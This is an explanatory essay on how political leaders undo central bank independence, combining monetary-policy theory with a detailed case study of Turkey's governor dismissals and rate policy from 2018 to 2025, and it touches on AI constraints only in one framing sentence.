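# How political leaders have eroded central bank independence, and what this implies for constraints on AI

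## What central bank independence is and how it can be undone

Central bank independence is the ability of a central bank to set monetary policy without elected leaders instructing or punishing it. Many governments have granted it since the 1980s, usually by giving interest-rate decisions to a governor or committee with a fixed term of office. An independent central bank is a delegated check, a power that a government hands to another body so that the body can refuse what the government wants. This raises the questions of why a leader would create such a body and what stops that leader, or the next one, from removing it. The same questions arise for an AI constraint, a rule that limits what an AI system will do for those who control it, because the people who adopt such a rule may later want to remove it.

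### Interest rates and elections

A central bank issues the currency, holds the country's foreign reserves, lends to commercial banks and sets a short-term interest rate, the policy rate. When it cuts the policy rate, commercial banks can borrow more cheaply, and they pass part of the saving on to home buyers and to firms that borrow to invest. Spending rises, and firms at first respond by hiring and producing more. Later, as spare workers and machines run short, they raise prices. A rate increase has the opposite effects.

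Some central banks behave roughly as if they followed the Taylor rule, named after the economist John Taylor. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Time Inconsistency and the Inflation Bias* (2014) gives it as i = i* + γ(πᵉ − π*) + δ(y − yₙ). Here i is the policy rate and i* its normal level, πᵉ is expected inflation and π* the inflation target, y is output and yₙ the output that the economy can sustain, and γ and δ measure how strongly the bank reacts to each gap. Under this rule, the bank raises the rate when expected inflation is above the target or output is above its sustainable level, regardless of when the next election is.

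Leaders do think about election dates. Output tends to respond to a rate cut sooner than prices do, so a well-timed cut can raise employment before an election and inflation only afterward. In a 2025 commentary from Michigan State University, political economists described low rates as "a potent, quick method to boost an economy". They added that politicians know the risks of pressuring a central bank, such as a bad reaction in financial markets, but may still find short-term control hard to resist.

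### Why a government would bind its own hands

The standard argument for delegation holds even when politicians are not short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government with agreed goals and full knowledge of how its policies work can still do badly by choosing the best action at each moment. In one of their examples, the government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, and nobody would if people believed that it would never pay for dams. But people know that once houses stand on the plain, dams become the best policy, so they build the houses and the army's engineers then build the dams. Economists use the term time inconsistency for this problem, in which a plan that is best at the outset stops being best once other people have acted on it.

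Inflation has the same structure. Workers and firms agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. A government that controls monetary policy can then push inflation above the expected rate to temporarily raise output and employment. *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) analyzes what happens when people anticipate this.

A compact version of the model needs one expression. The government wants to keep its loss small, and the loss is

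½π² + ½λ(π − πᵉ − k)²

where π is inflation, πᵉ the inflation that people expected, k the extra output the government wants and λ the weight it puts on output relative to inflation. Output exceeds its normal level by π − πᵉ, so only surprise inflation buys anything. Take λ = 0.5 and k = 4.

Suppose the government promises zero inflation and people believe it. If it keeps the promise, it gets no inflation and no extra output, and its loss is ½ × 0.5 × 4² = 4. But once people expect zero inflation, the government can do better by breaking the promise. For any given πᵉ, the loss is smallest when inflation is λ(πᵉ + k)/(1 + λ), which here is about 1.33 and reduces the loss to about 2.67. People can work this out too. If they expect inflation of 1, the government's best choice is 1.67, so their expectation was too low. If they expect 2, its best choice is also 2. Expected and actual inflation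 match only at π = λk, which is 2 here. The government then gets no extra output, and its loss is 2 + 4 = 6.

| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Extra output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People believe a zero-inflation promise and the government breaks it | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| People believe the promise and the government keeps it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| The government decides freely and people anticipate it | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

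The gap between the last two rows is the loss caused by what economists call inflation bias. The bias arises even though everyone in the model is rational and Barro and Gordon's policymaker wants exactly what the public wants. It does require k to be above zero, meaning that the government wants more output than the economy normally produces. Barro and Gordon justified this assumption by citing taxes and unemployment benefits that hold employment below its efficient level. The MIT notes raise the objection that a government could address such distortions directly, for instance with competition law, instead of using monetary policy.

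The bias survives that objection because governments have another use for surprise inflation, which shrinks the real value of public debt and so taxes people who hold money and bonds. In Barro and Gordon's model, a larger debt raises the equilibrium inflation rate. The most direct way to act on this motive is monetary financing, in which the central bank lends or gives the government money to spend. OMFIF's *Fed-Treasury tensions and the risk of fiscal dominance* (2025) uses "fiscal dominance" for the wider situation in which finance ministries force central banks to underwrite government debt or to lower rates because of it. Governments still have a motive to inflate away debt. Axios' *Two words that worry global central bankers the most* (2026) described them as under intense pressure to avoid the tax increases and benefit cuts that would improve their debt outlook, while long-term interest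 rates were climbing.

Barro and Gordon also considered whether a government's concern for its reputation could replace an enforced rule, and called reputation a "fragile approximation" to one. Suppose people believe the zero-inflation promise until the government first breaks it, and never again. With the numbers above, a government that cheats gains 1.33 once and loses 2 in every later year, so it will keep its promise if it values each year at more than 40% of the year before. A government that expects to be out of office soon may break it. And if everyone knows when the game ends, the government has no reason to keep its promise in the last period. People won't believe the promise in that period whatever the government does earlier, so it has no reason to keep it in the period before either, and so on back to the first.

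*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) proposed handing the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than society does. (Barro and Gordon had made a similar point in a footnote.) If society's λ is 0.5 but the central banker's is 0.1, inflation settles at 0.4 instead of 2, and society's loss, by its own standards, falls from 6 to 4.08. This is nearly as good as a promise that everyone believes, but it doesn't depend on people believing a promise.

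A central banker who puts more weight on inflation than society does also lets output fall further in bad times. Suppose oil prices jump enough to cut output by 3 if inflation did not move. A central banker with society's preferences lets inflation rise by 1, which limits the fall in output to 2. The one with λ = 0.1 lets output fall by about 2.7, and one who cared only about inflation would accept the full 3. Rogoff therefore concluded that the ideal central banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

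This argument assumes that the banker stays in office. Barro and Gordon left the costs of enforcing a commitment out of their comparison, and Rogoff's solution needs enforcement just as much, because a government tempted to inflate is equally tempted to replace a banker who refuses. Delegation helps only while the override cost, which is what a leader loses by overruling or removing a delegated check, exceeds what the leader gains by doing so.

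### The politics of delegation

Leaders rarely choose institutions on the basis of economic models. *The Politics of Central Bank Independence* (Fernández-Albertos 2015) surveys the political explanations for central bank independence. Parties in a coalition may distrust each other's ministers and prefer to leave interest rates to an outsider. A government that expects to lose power may delegate to constrain its successor. This implies that right-wing governments should delegate more often, but large cross-country studies do not support that prediction. Independence is more common, and holds up better in practice, in countries with many veto players, meaning people or bodies whose consent is needed to change a law or policy. Federal states are the usual example.

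According to *Central bank independence in Latin America* (2022), international financial institutions also promoted delegation as best practice, and financial markets rewarded it.

Self-interest may also explain why the same leader appoints a tough central banker and then pressures them. In Dziuda and Pflueger's *A Model of Politics and the Central Bank* (2026), voters compare an incumbent whose competence they can roughly judge with a challenger they know little about. A central bank that is strict on inflation makes a mediocre incumbent less dangerous to re-elect, because it limits the inflation that poor economic policy would cause. It also makes the challenger riskier, because the bank will do less to cushion unemployment if the challenger turns out badly. Both effects help the incumbent, who therefore wants a strict central banker.

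Once in office, though, the incumbent would gain from a burst of inflation that voters did not expect, because lower unemployment would make the incumbent look competent. This creates a motive for political pressure before elections, meaning public or private attempts to change the bank's decisions without changing its law. Voters in the model anticipate this, so it doesn't work, but the incumbent is still tempted to try. Dziuda and Pflueger found some support for the model in data from 20 developed countries between 1980 and 1998, where a one-standard-deviation stronger mandate for price stability was associated with a 7.5 percentage point higher chance of re-election. They do not present this as a causal estimate.

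Researchers disagree about whether central bank independence lowers inflation, or whether societies that dislike inflation tend to have both independent central banks and low inflation. *Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation* (Baumann, Schomaker and Rossi, 2021) did not find strong support for a causal effect. There is also a dispute about how independence fits with democracy. Interest rates help some people and hurt others, and Fernández-Albertos argues that this makes central banks unavoidably political, however technical their work. On that view, an elected government that wants to take back some of the central bank's power is not necessarily doing anything wrong.

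### Legal independence and actual independence

A central bank's legal independence is what constitutions, statutes and treaties grant it, which can differ from the independence it has in practice. Legal independence itself has several dimensions. For example, a bank may be free to choose its interest rate but not its goal. As EconoFact notes, the British government sets the Bank of England's 2% inflation target, while the US Federal Reserve itself decided that "stable prices" in its statute means 2% inflation.

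The best-known attempt to put numbers on all this is by Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*. They read the central bank laws of up to 72 countries from 1950 to 1989 and coded 16 features, each from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most). The features fall into four groups:

- the governor's appointment, term, dismissal and right to hold other government posts, with a weight of 0.20 in the total;
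- who makes monetary policy, who prevails in a conflict, and whether the bank has a part in the government's budget, with a weight of 0.15;
- how much priority the law gives to price stability, with a weight of 0.15;
- limits on lending to the government, with a weight of 0.50.

On dismissal, for instance, a country scores 1 if the law makes no provision for dismissing the governor, 0.83 if the law allows it only for reasons unrelated to policy, and 0 if the executive can do it unconditionally. The rule that scores 0.83 is close to what lawyers call for-cause removal, which means an official can be dismissed before the term ends only for a reason the law accepts. Overall scores for the 1980s ranged from 0.10 in Poland to 0.69 in West Germany.

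Dismissal rules make up 5% of the index, because they are one of four features averaged within a group that counts for a fifth of the total. If a legislature removed protection against policy-related dismissal and let the executive fire the governor at will, the country's score would fall by only about 0.04, even though the change might end the bank's independence.

Cukierman and colleagues themselves stressed that no law can specify who decides in every contingency, so tradition or power politics fills the gaps, and that people may not follow the law even where it is explicit. Argentine law gave the governor a four-year term, but by custom governors offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and between 1950 and 1989 they lasted about a year on average. Yet Argentina's score for legal independence in the 1980s, 0.40, was above the median.

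For this reason the same study also used the governor turnover rate, the average number of changes of central bank governor per year. Five changes in twenty years give a rate of 0.25. The idea is that a leader who often gets to choose a new governor can pick a compliant one, and that a governor who expects a short stay has little reason to plan beyond the next election. Since most electoral cycles last at least four years, Cukierman and colleagues put the danger threshold between 0.2 and 0.25. Above it, governors on average leave sooner than the politicians they deal with. Rates for 1950 to 1989 ranged from 0.03 in Iceland to 0.93 in Argentina. The legal length of the term was only weakly related to how long governors actually stayed.

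Governor turnover is only a rough inverse measure of central bank independence. Turnover can be low because governors always obey the government, which Cukierman and colleagues thought probably explained the very low rates in Iceland, Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom. Governors may also leave because of poor results, as Fernández-Albertos notes, so a high rate can reflect the bank's performance as much as political interference. An average over decades also hides single events, since one dismissal in ten otherwise quiet years gives a rate of 0.1, well below the threshold for concern.

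The legal index and the turnover rate were almost uncorrelated across countries, so the trend toward greater legal independence over the past forty years doesn't show how governments treated the people in charge of central banks. Baumann and colleagues cite a count of 266 reforms to central bank statutes between 1985 and 2012, of which 77% strengthened independence. Eijffinger and de Haan report in *Central bank independence* that the trend has continued, with 35 increases and 7 declines in legal independence after 2016.

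### The means of erosion

Cukierman and colleagues open their article with a children's story in which Frog puts some cookies in a box so that he and Toad will stop eating them. "But we can open the box," Toad replies. Frog ties string around it and puts it on a high shelf, and Toad points out that they own a ladder. Governments have similarly undone central bank independence in several ways, only some of which require a new law.

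- Dismissal is the plainest: the leader ends the governor's term early, either because the law allows it or by asserting a ground that the law accepts.
- Suspension takes the governor out of decisions while an inquiry or court case runs, before anyone has proved anything.
- In a forced resignation, the leader makes staying so costly or unpleasant that the governor goes, and the rules on dismissal never come into play.
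- Prosecutors can open a criminal case against the governor or a relative, which may supply a ground for removal or simply wear the governor down.
- Where a committee votes on interest rates, a legislature can enlarge the board and let the leader fill the new seats.
- A patient leader waits for the term to expire and makes a loyal appointment.
- Shorter terms bring that moment closer; Baumann and colleagues mention an Australian amendment of 2002 that turned a term of exactly five years for board members into one of up to five, at the appointer's discretion.
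- Through a narrower mandate, the legislature moves some of the bank's tasks or powers to a ministry and leaves the governor in office with less to decide.
- Seizure of reserves means that the government takes the bank's foreign currency or gold for its own spending or debts, which leaves the bank with less to defend the currency.

The standard measures pick up only some of this. Dismissals and forced resignations raise the turnover rate, and a shorter term for the governor can lower the legal index. Enlarging the board affects neither, because Cukierman and colleagues did not code its size. Appointing a loyalist at the normal end of a term looks the same in the data as any other succession.

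Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, assessed whether 317 appointments of central bank governors in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020 were political, using the appointee's ties to the government, international press coverage and a survey of academic economists. Appointments did not become less political as the laws improved. Where the bank had gained the power to set monetary policy, reforms meant to insulate the governor were associated with more political appointments. Ioannidou and colleagues interpret this as a "seesaw effect", in which politicians turn to another means of influencing the bank when a reform blocks one but leaves the balance of political power unchanged.

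## Turkey: governors dismissed by decree, 2018 to 2026

Turkey's central bank changed governors five times between July 2019 and February 2024, a rate of more than once a year and far above Cukierman and colleagues' danger threshold. Throughout that time, a clause in the central bank law allowed dismissal on only two narrow grounds. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan left this clause in place and removed governors under other rules, which his government had issued in July 2018 as the country moved from a parliamentary to a presidential system.

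### The law after the 2001 reform

Parliament passed Central Bank Law 1211 in 1970 and rewrote much of it in April 2001, after a banking and currency crisis, to bring it closer to the European Union's requirements for membership. Yeşiladali (2006), writing from inside the bank in *The Structure and Functions of the Türkiye Cumhuriyet Merkez Bankasi*, described how the amendments made price stability the bank's primary objective and let the bank choose its own instruments for reaching it. They also prohibited the bank from financing government deficits and set up a monetary policy committee, whose meetings a Treasury official could attend without a vote. Article 4 barred any authority from giving the bank instructions, though the government still set the inflation target jointly with the bank.

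The cabinet appointed the governor for a renewable term of five years, a rule that predated the reform. Under Article 28, it could remove a governor in only two situations:

- the governor broke the prohibitions in Article 27, for instance by taking another job, engaging in trade or buying shares in a company;
- the governor could no longer perform the duties of the office.

Neither ground has anything to do with interest rates, so the clause would earn 0.83 for dismissal on Cukierman and colleagues' index.

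The protection had two weak points even then. Law 1211 did not itself give a dismissed governor the right to sue, although Yeşiladali argued that general administrative law did, because it lets anyone challenge an official act that violates their personal rights. Yeşiladali also wrote that the permitted reasons for dismissal were those in the bank's own law "and in other relevant legislation". Another statute could therefore add grounds, which is roughly what happened twelve years later.

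### What changed in July 2018

Voters narrowly approved the presidential system in a referendum in April 2017. In May 2018 parliament passed Law 7142, which authorised the cabinet to adapt existing statutes to the new constitution by decree-law, which has the same force as an act of parliament. The cabinet used this power to issue Decree-Law 703, which took effect on 9 July 2018, the day Erdoğan took the oath for his new term.

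Decree-Law 703 deleted the clause of Law 1211 under which the cabinet appointed the governor for five years, as Free Malaysia Today's *Turkey removes clause on five-year term for central bank governor* (2018) reported. It also deleted a requirement that deputy governors have ten years' experience, and added supplementary Article 35, on appointing and removing senior officials, to Decree-Law 375, an older text on public-sector staff.

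Erdoğan issued his first presidential decrees on 10 July. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *President to appoint central bank governor for 4 year period*, the president would now appoint the governor, the deputy governors and the members of the monetary policy committee for four years. In Presidential Decree No. 3, Erdoğan also claimed a general power to dismiss senior officials, although Article 28 remained unchanged.

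The governor's term had become one year shorter, but the larger change was in who controlled it. Appointing a governor had required a decree of the whole cabinet, and Central Banking's *Erdoğan tightens grip on central bank with sweeping decree* described how the prime minister and cabinet lost several such powers to the president. The length of the term, once set by a statute that only parliament or a cabinet with parliament's authorisation could change, was now set by a decree that the president could rewrite alone.

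The lira slid about 3% after Erdoğan announced his new cabinet, with his son-in-law, Berat Albayrak, in charge of the economy. By the next morning it had recovered most of its overnight loss, and the yield on ten-year government bonds had fallen slightly, from 17.35% to 17.11%. These figures don't separate investors' reaction to the central bank changes from their reaction to Albayrak's appointment, but together the two did Erdoğan little harm that week.

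### Whether the dismissals were lawful

The legal scholar Cem Tecimer concluded in *"Is the Turkish Central Bank Independent?" as an Uninteresting Question* (Verfassungsblog, 2020) that the first two dismissals were probably unconstitutional. He examined both of the rules Erdoğan had relied on.

The presidential decree let Erdoğan dismiss senior officials at will. But under the Turkish constitution, a statute prevails over a presidential decree when the two conflict, and Law 1211, a statute, permits the governor's dismissal on only two grounds. Tecimer therefore considered the decree void as applied to the governor.

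The argument based on the decree-law was harder to rebut, because the decree-law ranked equally with Law 1211. According to Tecimer's summary, it allowed top officials to be dismissed for poor performance as well as for the reasons given in their own governing laws. When two rules of equal rank conflict, lawyers often apply the more specific one. Law 1211 deals specifically with the governor, so a president who wanted to dismiss governors at will should have had that law amended.

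A defender of the dismissals could reply that a later statute normally prevails over an earlier one, and that the decree-law came 17 years after the reform of Law 1211. The government's broader argument rested on Article 104 of the constitution, which lists appointing senior officials and ending their duties among the president's powers. On this reading, a statute can't take away a power that the constitution grants. Tecimer objected that the article doesn't mention firing at will. A statute can limit the grounds for ending an official's duties without removing the power to do so, just as it can set qualifications for appointees without removing the power to appoint. The government's reading would also make every senior official's fixed term unenforceable against the president, which is a lot to infer from one item in a list of powers.

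Tecimer suggested two equally likely reasons why the government left Article 28 in place when it had just rewritten so much else. Either it no longer cared about even the appearance of legality, or its lawyers overlooked the clause in a rushed transition. Amending it afterwards would have meant a debate in parliament, which is more trouble than a decree even with a compliant majority. Article 28 could only help a governor who was willing to challenge a dismissal in court, as a Federal Reserve governor did in the United States in 2025. When Erdoğan dismissed Naci Ağbal in March 2021, Ağbal publicly thanked him.

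### Five exits in under five years

| Governor | In office | Policy rate at exit | How the term ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murat Çetinkaya | April 2016 to July 2019 | 24% | Dismissed by decree |
| Murat Uysal | July 2019 to November 2020 | 10.25% | Dismissed by decree |
| Naci Ağbal | November 2020 to March 2021 | 19% | Dismissed by decree |
| Şahap Kavcıoğlu | March 2021 to June 2023 | 8.5% | Replaced and moved to the banking regulator |
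| Hafize Gaye Erkan | June 2023 to February 2024 | 45% | Announced her resignation, but the decree removed her |

**Çetinkaya** had raised the policy rate to 24% in September 2018, after a currency crisis, and kept it there. By June 2019 inflation had fallen from a peak of about 25% to under 16%, and Erdoğan wanted cuts. He dismissed Çetinkaya on 6 July 2019, 21 months before the end of the five-year term for which the cabinet had appointed him. The decree gave no reason, but Erdoğan soon said publicly that he had repeatedly told the governor to cut rates and the governor had not done so. Erdoğan was treating disobedience on monetary policy as poor performance, although Article 28 had excluded such disobedience as a ground for dismissal. Uysal, the deputy governor who replaced Çetinkaya, cut the rate by 4.25 percentage points within three weeks. In August the bank removed its chief economist,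 Hakan Kara, and several other senior officials.

**Uysal** cut the rate to 8.25% by May 2020, well below inflation, and the lira weakened. He raised it to 10.25% in September, but the lira kept falling. Erdoğan dismissed him on 7 November, with the lira near a record low, and again the decree gave no reason. This time he had removed a governor who had largely done what he wanted, and the successor, the former finance minister Ağbal, promptly raised rates. Albayrak resigned as finance minister on 8 November. According to Tecimer, most Turkish commentators thought he was reacting at least partly to Uysal's dismissal. Tecimer saw the episode as evidence of a limit on one-man rule, because quarrels within the president's circle make a decision more damaging for him, even though they may not prevent it. Tecimer also suspected that a loyal governor cannot easily remake an established institution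 with its own conventions.

**Ağbal** raised the policy rate to 15% in November, 17% in December and 19% on 18 March 2021. The last increase was twice what most analysts had expected. Erdoğan dismissed him two days later, four months after appointing him, again without giving a reason. According to YetkinReport's *Erdoğan dismisses Central Bank governor after news report* (2021), the new governor, Kavcıoğlu, was a former lawmaker from Erdoğan's party and a former deputy chair of the state-owned Halkbank. He had also criticised high interest rates in a newspaper column. When markets opened the following Monday, the lira fell as much as 15%, a far bigger reaction than to the legal changes of 2018.

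Under **Kavcıoğlu**, the turnover spread to the rest of the bank's leadership. Deputy governors serve on the monetary policy committee, so replacing them changes who votes on interest rates. The bank's records list replacements for two deputies in March and May 2021. Erdoğan dismissed two more, Uğur Namık Küçük and Semih Tümen, on 14 October, together with another committee member, Abdullah Yavaş. Tümen had held the post for less than five months. By the end of the year, only one of the three deputies, Emrah Şener, had served under an earlier governor. The October dismissals came between the first rate cut of that autumn and the second, which was twice as large.

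Kavcıoğlu lasted longer than either of his two predecessors, and he left when Erdoğan changed course after the 2023 election. Erdoğan appointed Erkan governor on 9 June 2023 and made Kavcıoğlu head of the banking regulator. Kavcıoğlu's term ended early, but the move was closer to a transfer than a punishment.

**Erkan**, the first woman to lead the bank, seems to have left for reasons that had little to do with interest rates. Newspapers had reported allegations that her father used an office, staff and vehicles at the bank and interfered in its affairs. On 2 February 2024 she announced on social media that she had asked to resign, citing a campaign of character assassination and the need to protect her child. The finance minister, Mehmet Şimşek, called the decision "entirely personal". But YetkinReport's *Turkish Central Bank Governor Erkan "removed from office"* (2024) cites sources who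 said Şimşek had proposed her resignation to the presidency. The decree in the next day's official gazette stated that the president had removed her under supplementary Article 35 and Presidential Decree No. 3, and did not mention a resignation.

The same decree appointed her deputy, Fatih Karahan, as governor, partly under Article 25 of Law 1211, the central bank law. But the presidency removed her under other rules rather than the law's dismissal clause, Article 28.

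Counts of the governors Erdoğan has "fired" therefore vary. Çetinkaya, Uysal and Ağbal were plainly dismissed. Erkan is a fourth if one goes by the decree instead of her announcement, and including Kavcıoğlu's transfer makes five. Erdoğan dismissed Çetinkaya and Ağbal over high rates, but he dismissed Uysal during a slump in the lira that low rates had helped to cause, so the dismissals do not all reflect the same position on monetary policy. But each governor's tenure depended on what the president wanted at the time.

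### A president who thinks high rates cause inflation

Erdoğan has said for years that interest causes inflation. He has called himself an enemy of interest and, in late 2021, invoked Islamic teaching against it. The claim about inflation has some economic reasoning behind it, since firms borrow to pay for wages and stock and may pass higher interest costs on to customers. Most economists accept that this effect exists but think two others outweigh it. Higher rates reduce spending, and they attract money into the currency, which makes imports cheaper.

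This belief gives a leader less reason to delegate monetary policy. In Barro and Gordon's model, the policymaker knows that low rates bring inflation and would gladly accept a constraint that held. A leader who thinks that low rates reduce inflation sees no temptation to restrain. To such a leader, a governor who keeps rates high is harming the country by mistake, and dismissing the governor corrects the mistake. The prospect of higher inflation is normally a large part of what deters leaders from overriding a central bank, whereas this leader expects inflation to fall. The reaction of financial markets remains a deterrent, but a leader can blame a falling currency on speculators or foreign enemies, as Erdoğan has often done.

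It is hard to know how far Erdoğan's belief about interest rates drove policy. *Exchange Rate and Inflation Under Weak Monetary Policy* (Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Lee, 2022) treats it as the main cause, partly because the usual alternative explanation, a pressing need to inflate away government debt, fits Turkey badly. Public debt was low relative to the economy when policy loosened, and the price of insuring that debt against default suggested that investors were not worried about it. This evidence does not count against an electoral motive, however. Low rates supported credit and employment before the 2023 election, and Erdoğan accepted high rates within weeks of winning it. He had also accepted them for a few months in the winter of 2020, when the lira was in trouble. So he either held the belief less firmly than he claimed or was willing to act against it when the harm from low rates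 became large enough.

### The rate cuts of 2021

The bank cut its policy rate from 19% to 18% in September 2021, to 16% in October, to 15% in November and to 14% in December. Inflation was already close to 20% when the cuts began, about four times the official target of 5%. Daily Sabah, a pro-government newspaper, reported that Kavcıoğlu told investors the first cut had little to do with the fall in the lira that followed and that policy was still tight enough. A dollar cost a little over 8 lira at the start of September and briefly more than 18 on 20 December.

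Gürkaynak and colleagues treated this period as a natural experiment. Central banks normally change rates in response to the economy, which makes it hard to separate the effects of a rate change from those of the economic conditions that prompted it. In Turkey, policy changed because of a belief about interest rates, largely independently of economic conditions.

They started with the strongest case for Erdoğan's view, a theory known as the neo-Fisher effect. The nominal interest rate is roughly the real interest rate plus expected inflation. If monetary policy cannot affect the real rate in the long run, and the real rate is 2%, then a nominal rate held at 7% forever is consistent only with 5% inflation. It seems to follow that a country could get to 5% inflation by setting the rate at 7% and leaving it there.

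Gürkaynak and colleagues accepted that this can work, provided that people take the cut as a sign that the central bank is now aiming for lower inflation and believe that it will succeed. The lower expectations then do the work, and the low rate merely fits them. To see what happens when people don't believe it, take the Taylor rule without its output term:

i = r + π\* + φ(π − π\*)

Here r is the real interest rate in normal times, and φ is how strongly the bank reacts when inflation, π, misses its target, π\*. Suppose r is 2%, π\* is 5% and inflation is 20%. A bank with φ = 1.5 sets the rate at 29.5%, well above inflation, which makes borrowing expensive and saving attractive. With φ = 0.5, it sets the rate at 14.5%, below inflation, so borrowers repay less than they borrowed in real terms and savers lose by holding the currency.

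The most important condition is that φ is above 1, which is called the Taylor principle. When it holds, the bank raises the rate by more than any increase in inflation, so the real rate rises and slows spending. If φ is below 1, the real rate falls whenever inflation rises, and the extra spending pushes inflation up further. Nothing then anchors expectations. If people see low rates alongside high inflation and don't believe the bank is aiming for lower inflation, the remaining explanation is that φ has fallen.

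Gürkaynak and colleagues estimated that Turkish policy first stopped satisfying the Taylor principle and later had a negative φ, meaning the bank cut rates as inflation rose. Between September and December 2021, for example, annual inflation rose from 19.6% to 36% while the bank cut its policy rate from 18% to 14%. The real rate, measured against the past year's inflation, fell from about −2% to −22%.

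The study also found that the price of a dollar in lira rose by about 420% between early 2003 and September 2021, before most of the lira's fall that autumn. The average rise for other emerging-market currencies was roughly 30%. Most of the gap had opened since 2011. Until then, Turkish inflation had moved broadly in line with inflation elsewhere, though at a higher level. After 2011, the underlying trends in inflation and the exchange rate moved together so closely that forecasts of the lira based on inflation were more accurate than assuming no change, which is rare for exchange rates.

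Gürkaynak and colleagues link the divergence after 2011 to weaker institutions and loose monetary policy, though they call their evidence on institutions suggestive. If they are right, the bank's actual independence had been declining for about seven years before the government reduced its legal independence by changing the governor's term in 2018. The 2018 decrees made it easier to remove a governor who resisted, but political pressure had apparently been effective without them.

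In *Unorthodox Monetary Policy Leads to Rising Inflation and a Depreciating Currency*, a summary of their research, Gürkaynak and colleagues report that longer-term interest rates rose despite the low policy rate, including rates on government bonds and consumer loans. Lenders who expect years of high inflation demand compensation for it, whatever the central bank charges for short-term money.

### Defending the lira without raising rates

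Having ruled out higher rates, the government looked for other ways to support the currency, including selling foreign reserves. In 2019 and 2020, while Uysal was cutting rates, state-owned banks sold dollars that the central bank supplied. The opposition put the total at $128 billion and campaigned on the question of where the money had gone. The central bank sold more in December 2021 and again before the 2023 election. By late May 2023 its net reserves, meaning what it held minus what it owed in foreign currency, were below zero for the first time since 2002.

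The other was a protected-deposit scheme, known by its Turkish initials as KKM, which Erdoğan announced on 20 December 2021. Savers who kept their money in lira for a fixed period received interest and, if the lira had fallen by more than the interest covered, compensation for the difference. For example, someone who deposited 100,000 lira for six months at an annual rate of 14% would earn 7,000 lira in interest. If the price of a dollar in lira rose by 20% in that time, the state would add 13,000 lira, leaving the saver as well off as if they had held dollars. The Treasury paid the compensation on accounts opened with lira, and the central bank paid it on accounts converted from foreign currency, until the central bank took over the whole cost in 2023.

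The scheme stopped the panic, and the lira recovered sharply that night. But it moved the exchange-rate risk from savers to the state. Whenever the lira fell, the central bank had to create more lira to compensate savers, which came close to monetary financing of a government programme. The bank lost 818 billion lira in 2023, largely because of these payments. Closing the scheme took years. Balances peaked at about $140 billion and had fallen to $11 billion by the time the bank stopped new accounts and renewals for individuals in August 2025, according to Al Ain's *TCMB'den Kur Korumalı Mevduat sürecine dair analiz*. The last accounts were due to mature that December.

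Neither measure brought inflation down. Official annual inflation reached 85.5% in October 2022, the highest in 24 years. Few other countries came near that rate, even though energy prices had jumped around the world after Russia invaded Ukraine. The bank kept cutting its policy rate, which was down to 8.5% by February 2023. The official inflation figure may be too low. Erdoğan had replaced the head of the statistics agency in January 2022, and ENAG, a group of independent researchers, put inflation that October at about 185%.

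### The return to high rates

Erdoğan won re-election on 28 May 2023 and then reversed his monetary policy. He appointed Şimşek, a former finance minister whom investors trusted, and Şimşek promised a return to "rational" policies. Erkan raised the policy rate from 8.5% to 15% at her first meeting in June and to 45% by January 2024. Karahan raised it to 50% in March.

No institution forced Erdoğan to change course. Parliament had not restored the five-year term, no court had reinstated a governor, and Article 28 was as easy to ignore as before. He changed course because continuing as before had become too damaging, with reserves exhausted and inflation still around 40%, and because he had just won a new five-year term and could withstand an unpopular policy. The economic consequences constrained him only after the damage had occurred. An independent central bank is supposed to prevent such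 damage, but one that needs the president's permission to raise rates can do so only while that permission lasts.

### The Constitutional Court and parliament

The main opposition party challenged Decree-Law 703 in 2018. The Constitutional Court ruled on 7 December 2023 but did not publish its decision until 4 June 2024, almost six years after the decree-law took effect. By then Erdoğan had dismissed three governors, replaced a fourth and removed a fifth.

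The court annulled many of the decree-law's provisions, mostly because the cabinet had legislated where parliament should have. According to the Turkish Constitutional Court's *Press Release concerning the Decision Annulling Certain Provisions of Decree-Law no. 703* (2024), a decree-law must stay within the authority that parliament gave the cabinet and must not deal with subjects that the constitution reserves for statutes. Some provisions had nothing to do with adapting the law to the presidential system, and others regulated rights that only parliament could regulate. The court also rejected some provisions for their content. Where the only problem was that the cabinet had made the rules, a government with a majority in parliament can pass them again as statutes.

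Turkey's top court annulled, among other provisions, those that allowed the president to dismiss the central bank governor before the end of the term, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Top court's ruling won't affect presidential powers, says minister*. The court gave parliament a year to legislate before the annulment took effect. The justice minister, Yılmaz Tunç, said the president's powers would remain intact.

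The provisions the court struck down included all but one paragraph of Supplementary Article 35, which the presidency had cited to remove Erkan. The judges had voted to annul it eight weeks before her removal, but it was still formally in force because the decision had not been published.

Parliament responded to the ruling in stages. In the budget committee, the opposition member Rahmi Aşkın Türeli complained that the package under discussion was the fourth to deal with the same annulment, according to a transcript from the Turkish parliament (TBMM). Members of Erdoğan's party submitted one of the bills, *Bazı Kanunlar ile 375 sayılı Kanun Hükmünde Kararnamede Değişiklik Yapılmasına Dair Kanun* (2025), on 11 April 2025. Its sponsors said they were re-enacting a large part of the annulled rules word for word and revising others. Article 28 would restore the rules in supplementary Article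 35 on appointing and removing senior officials. None of the bill's 32 articles amends Law 1211.

On 21 May 2025 parliament passed Law 7548, which has the same title as the April bill but different contents. The version in the Resmî Gazete, Turkey's official gazette, restores several other provisions that the court had annulled but contains no article on the central bank. It refers to officials covered by supplementary Article 35 and preserves existing rules on senior administrators. This suggests that lawmakers expected Article 35 to remain in force after the court's June deadline, but the evidence is inconclusive because one paragraph of that article had survived the ruling.

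The court had given parliament an opportunity to restore the governor's protection, but the majority used its bills to keep the president's powers. Neither bill restored the governor's five-year term or stated that Article 28 of Law 1211 prevails over the general rules on senior officials, though either change would have taken only a sentence.

### Karahan's tenure

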